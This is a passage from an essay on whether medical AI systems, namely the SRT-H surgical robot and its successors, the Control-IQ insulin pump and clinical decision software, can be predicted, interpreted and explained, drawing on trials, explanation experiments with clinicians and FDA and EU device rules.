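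According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the high-level policy produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a flag. The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is set, and the task instruction otherwise. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the high-level policy processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body, every three seconds. The low-level policy uses images from both the endoscope and cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement at a time.

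The team trained both networks on recordings of people operating the robot on pig organs. In some recordings, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers and then recovered, so that the networks would also learn to correct mistakes.

A surgeon can read each instruction and replace it. The Robot Report describes spoken commands such as "grab the gallbladder head", and Axel Krieger, one of the developers, told Science Friday that the supervising surgeon could always stop the robot and finish by hand. The instruction is also better evidence of why the robot moved as it did than a separate commentary would be, because the low-level policy receives the instruction as an input.

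The instruction can still fail to match the movement. In one video on the project page, the clip applier moves to clip both tubes at once, and the high-level policy then corrects it to clip only one. A surgeon who had read the instruction and looked away would have expected the wrong movement for up to three seconds. The tester can measure how often this happens by running the robot on a removed organ, changing "left tube" to "right tube" in the instruction, and checking whether the robot changes sides.

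The instructions can also be wrong. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy chose the right next step 97 per cent of the time, set the flag correctly 95 per cent of the time, and picked the right correction from 18 possibilities 70 per cent of the time. A hypothetical five-minute operation would have 100 instructions, about three of them naming the wrong step. Moving on a moment early may do no harm, but skipping a clip before a cut could cause bleeding.

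In the trials, the robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig gallbladders that it had not seen in training. People intervened only to change its tools and load clips. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per operation. By the formula for clean runs, eight successes in eight operations are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent. Counting the 136 completed steps instead gives an upper bound of 2.2 per cent per step, but at that rate the chance of at least one failure in 17 steps is again 31 per cent.

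The organs had also been removed from the animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, though the robot still worked when red dye was used to simulate blood. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41 per cent longer.

A surgeon can easily forecast the next step, because the steps come in a known order. Corrections are harder to foresee, and a forecasting test should score them separately, since good forecasts of a hundred routine instructions could hide poor forecasts of six corrections. To test interpretability, the tester would show surgeons the instruction, sometimes a wrong one, and record whether they stop the robot in time. The results on the project page cover the robot's success, duration and recovery, but not what a surgeon can understand from it.

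Three seconds is too short for a surgeon to check a cut. But the robot already pauses so that somebody can swap the clip applier for the cutter, and the surgeon could inspect every clip then. This would add little time and wouldn't depend on the surgeon reading anything quickly.

After an error, a reviewer could use the saved instructions to tell whether the high-level policy had chosen the wrong tube or the low-level policy had missed the right one. These faults need different repairs. The instructions would not show why the high-level policy chose the wrong tube, so engineers would have to replay the images with parts changed. To replay the movement, they would need the wrist cameras' images. Outsiders can at least look for similar cases in *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of over 18,000 demonstrations of the same phase of surgery on 34 pig organs.

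### The successors of 2026

*Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project that includes several of SRT-H's developers, pooled 780 hours of recordings from more than 50 institutions and trained GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model. GR00T-H completed a whole suturing task in 5 of 20 trials (Wilson interval 11 to 47 per cent), while every other model tested completed none. On a different sequence of 29 suturing steps, using removed tissue, it averaged 64 per cent success. If each step independently succeeded 64 per cent of the time, the robot would complete all 29 without help about once in 400,000 attempts. Nelson and colleagues call current surgical models fragile.

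*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing rabbits' appendixes with hand-held instruments. The policy then controlled two robot arms to operate on four other live rabbits. It completed three of the operations, including the cut with an electrically heated instrument, and all four animals survived the week of observation. With only four operations, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 30 and 95 per cent.

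The surgeon pressed a key to tell this robot which phase of the operation it was in. Software was supposed to identify the phase from the camera picture, but its answer matched the surgeon's on only 24.6 per cent of the control steps. In a simulator, the policy completed the full approach in 81 per cent of runs when it received the correct phase and in 25 per cent when it relied on software trained on video of the demonstrations. The phase therefore steers the movement, and a surgeon who sets it knows the goal of the robot's movements. But this requires the surgeon's constant attention, just as choosing each destination for the firefighting robot required the operator's.

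Fixed limits made the worst outcomes easier to rule out. The heated instrument could fire only if its jaw was closed, the policy had requested it twice in a row, and three other conditions held. The robot would also abort if an instrument strayed more than 5 millimetres from its entry point in the abdominal wall, and under the policy's control the largest error was 0.84 millimetres. In the fourth rabbit, a limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act. Because a written rule had triggered the stop, the team could trace it to the awkward position in which the surgeon had handed over the arm.

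The operating envelope was looser. Before each handover to the robot, the surgeon compared six readings with the range seen in the demonstrations. In two of the three successful operations, only four of the six were within that range. A hospital would have to decide beforehand whether to allow a handover in those conditions.

As Yee and colleagues retrained more of the network that processes images, its average error in predicting the surgeons' recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142. But the share of simulated runs in which an instrument pushed too far from its entry point rose from 6 to 69 per cent. There were only 16 runs per setting, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. A supplier's figures for how closely a robot matches surgeons' movements therefore don't establish that it is safe.

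Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built an alarm for robots of this sort. They trained a network only on successful runs to predict what the camera should show a few steps later, given the recent images and commanded movements. The alarm goes off if the real image fits the prediction badly, with the threshold set by the conformal method described earlier. They argue that a policy's own confidence is not enough to detect failures, since its commands can look steady while a cable-driven instrument moves differently from what was commanded.

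On four tasks with 20 kinds of failure, their main model detected 95.6 per cent of failures and gave a false alarm in 2.5 per cent of successful runs. The averages over four training runs of the same design were 93.4 and 4.7 per cent. If the 2.5 per cent rate held for each of SRT-H's 17 steps and errors were independent, about 35 per cent of faultless operations would contain at least one false alarm. The average delay was about one second, and scissors can close faster than that. The alarm could alert a surgeon to look more closely, but it doesn't identify the cause and can't replace the check before the cut.

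### Closed-loop insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the body over time and can lead to a dangerous build-up of acids, while too much can make a person unconscious within hours. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading every five minutes and a controller adjusts an insulin pump. Most systems are hybrid, so the wearer still has to enter meals into the system.

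Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ has rules that fit in a table. It forecasts the wearer's glucose half an hour ahead and acts on the forecast. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre.

| Forecast glucose | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the wearer's programmed rate |
| Above 160 | Increases it |
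| Above 180 | Can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

These are the standard settings, which change for sleep and exercise. A wearer who knows them can usually predict the direction of the next change from her glucose and its trend, though probably not the exact amount. She can also predict what happens when the automation fails, because the pump returns to the programmed rate if the sensor's signal disappears for more than 20 minutes.

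Control-IQ calculates the correction dose needed to bring glucose down to its target of 110, but gives only 60 per cent of it. Suppose a wearer's glucose is forecast to be 260 and one unit of insulin lowers it by 50. Lowering it to 110 would take 3 units, so the pump gives 1.8. If the sensor is wrong and her glucose is really 110, those 1.8 units would eventually lower it by 90, to a life-threatening 20, unless she ate something in time. The dose limit reduces and delays the harm from a bad reading but doesn't eliminate it. She also needs an alarm, ideally one that doesn't depend on the same sensor, and a finger-prick test when the sensor reading doesn't match how she feels.

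In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave falsely low readings, and reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths that might be connected. A controller that received such readings would withhold insulin as its rules require, which would be harmful even though anyone who knew the reading could predict it.

While running, Control-IQ shows its current state well. The screen displays the wearer's glucose, its trend and how much insulin is still active, and a symbol changes colour when the pump increases, reduces or stops the background insulin. A wearer can test her understanding by covering the symbol and guessing its colour.

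After a night on an automated insulin pump, a user can compare the recorded glucose readings, doses and alarms. If she wakes with a reading of 280 mg/dL, and the record shows that the pump raised its rate at midnight and gave a correction every hour without lowering her glucose, the controller did what its rules required. She should suspect that the tube under her skin is blocked. If the record instead shows a sudden dip at 3 a.m. that vanished within half an hour, she may have been lying on the sensor, which can squeeze it and lower the reading. Neither explanation is certain, and the record won't show a snack she didn't enter. A reviewer who wants to check each dose against the rules also needs the forecast behind it and the settings in force that night.

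Some insulin controllers adapt to the wearer. Insulet's Omnipod 5 updates its estimate of the wearer's insulin needs with each pump change, about every three days. This may improve glucose control, but the same glucose reading can lead to a different dose a month later, so anyone investigating a dose needs the estimate in use when it was given.

Updates can also cause faults outside the dosing rules. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting. This caused constant Bluetooth traffic that drained the pump's battery, and some pumps shut down early. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted 224 injuries and no deaths. A forecasting test limited to doses would have missed this fault.

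The evidence that Control-IQ works is far stronger than the evidence for any autonomous surgeon. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues assigned 168 people to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without it. With Control-IQ, time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 per cent of the day, or by nearly two and a half hours. Without it, the figure stayed at 59 per cent. These results are evidence of benefit, but not of how well wearers could predict what their pumps would do.

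### Can proven accuracy replace explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that a trial like this can be enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also led doctors to useless or harmful treatments. London contends that patients will be worse off if doctors accept less accurate software in order to get explanations. As a condition of his argument, he says regulators should limit each system to the tasks for which somebody has tested its accuracy and reliability.

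Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticize the explanations themselves in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map on a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the software responded to fluid, the texture of the image or something irrelevant. The doctor assumes it found what she would have looked for, and so trusts the software more than she should. Ghassemi and her colleagues conclude that current methods cannot reliably justify a decision about an individual patient, and recommend thorough validation instead, though they think the methods can help developers find faults.

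One reply to London is that accuracy measured elsewhere may not hold for a particular patient. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a commercial warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that it missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis. This example supports local testing more than explanation, and London could accept it because his condition rules out relying on figures from other hospitals.

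The reliability of explanations can also vary between hospitals. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined software that rates surgeons' skill from video. Its explanations were more reliable for one group of surgeons than for another at one hospital, equally reliable for both at a second, and less reliable for the first group at a third. A hospital that wants explanations therefore has to validate them as well.

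The other reply, that people must be able to find and correct errors, is harder for London to answer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The readable rules learned from hospital records included one that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. Software that used the pattern to decide who could go home would have sent away people in danger. The team rejected its most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern without anybody noticing.

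London can answer that a trial of the software in use would have exposed the fault. It probably would have, if enough patients with asthma took part, but some of them would have been harmed first. This is a reason to make models interpretable to engineers, so that they can check what a model has learned before the trial, and to keep a record that lets investigators find the cause of an error. It does not justify showing a heat map to a doctor who is treating a patient. Experiments are needed to find out whether the heat map helps her.

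### What clinicians did with explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients who were struggling to breathe. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time. Sound AI advice raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with a heat map. The team also tested biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without a heat map and by 9.1 points with one. This difference of about 2 points was not significant, and the data are compatible with heat maps having any effect from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Heat maps may therefore help a little when the advice is biased, but clinicians who saw them still did much worse than with no AI.

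Intensive-care decisions often have no agreed right answer. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure from computer descriptions of patients with sepsis. On different cases, each doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommendation with a list of the features that had influenced it most.

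The recommendation alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those prescribed without advice, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted them by 85, so the explanation added no influence. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were also unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice, and several said that the listed features made no physiological sense. The cases had no agreed correct dose, so the experiment could not show whether these shifts made the doses better or worse.

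The next studies from intensive care included deliberately unsafe advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2025), doctors examined a mannequin in a simulated ward, proposed a prescription to a bedside nurse, and then saw the AI's advice with an explanation. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not look noticeably longer at the explanations that came with them. They seem to have sensed a problem without using the explanation to identify it. In another 2025 simulation, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the advice. Doctors whose first doses were unusual were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital can't easily identify in advance which doctors need protecting.

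The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy unaided, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with a heat map added. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and it might have come from extra practice, since the heat map always came last.

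Explanations in words did better in a randomised experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Its 101 physicians diagnosed radiology cases without help, with a language model's bare answer, with a list of possible diagnoses, or with the model's step-by-step reasoning. The preprint reported that the reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 per cent compared with no help and 7.2 per cent compared with the bare answer. Physicians can check such reasoning against the image more easily than they can check a coloured patch. But the groups had only 23 to 30 people each, and an average gain doesn't show how physicians fared when the model was wrong. Convincing reasoning might improve average accuracy while making wrong answers harder to reject.

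A trial must include bad advice to show whether explanations improve clinicians' judgment or only make them more compliant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explained advice, but all the advice in the study was correct, so anything that made clinicians more compliant would have improved their scores. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) has a better design. Clinicians chose insulin doses alone, then with the AI's dose, then with an explanation as well. In ten cases the researchers shuffled the explanation so that it no longer made sense, and did not tell the clinicians. If a nonsensical explanation helps as much as the real one, clinicians are responding to its presence and not its content. However, the researchers combined dose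 accuracy and confidence in one score. A hospital that repeats the test should report them separately, because greater confidence in a wrong dose is harmful.

Together these experiments give hospitals little reason to expect that a heat map or a list of features will protect patients from faulty advice. Step-by-step reasoning is more promising, but hospitals should test it with wrong advice before relying on it.

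### What device rules require

The FDA treats insulin controllers that connect to separate pumps and sensors as moderate-risk devices and sets specific conditions for them. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class. Several provisions in these rules correspond to the three requirements, although neither set of rules uses the requirements themselves.

| Requirement | United States | European Union |
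|---|---|---|
| Predictability | For insulin controllers: clinical evidence of performance, and a safe response when a connection fails | Software that performs repeatably and reliably as intended; means of preventing dangerous amounts of energy or drugs |
| Interpretability | For insulin controllers: a study showing that the intended users can use the device safely | Understandable controls and indicators; alarms on devices that monitor patients for dangerous changes |
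| Explainability | For insulin controllers: a stored record of commands, faults, alarms and lost connections. For all devices: the manufacturer investigates deaths and serious injuries and evaluates their cause | The manufacturer investigates serious incidents |

The US rule on records comes closest to a requirement in the smoke robot's contract, because it lists what the controller must store. But it doesn't require anyone to show that a reviewer can find the cause from the record. The user study has a similar gap, since a wearer can pass by responding correctly to each alarm without being able to forecast any dose. A hospital or health service that wants pass marks has to put them in the purchase contract, because the EU AI Act doesn't set them either.

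Surgical robots such as SRT-H are research prototypes. In the United States, their developers would need the FDA's permission and an ethics board's approval before trying them on patients. EU countries also require authorisation for such a study. At that stage, while the design is still easy to change, regulators could ask for tests of what the supervising surgeon can foresee and read.

US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from device regulation if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify. The EU has no such exemption, and generally places software that informs diagnosis or treatment above its lowest risk class. The US condition is reasonable only if doctors actually review the basis for recommendations and notice bad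 ones. In the intensive-care simulation, doctors paid no more attention to the on-screen explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.
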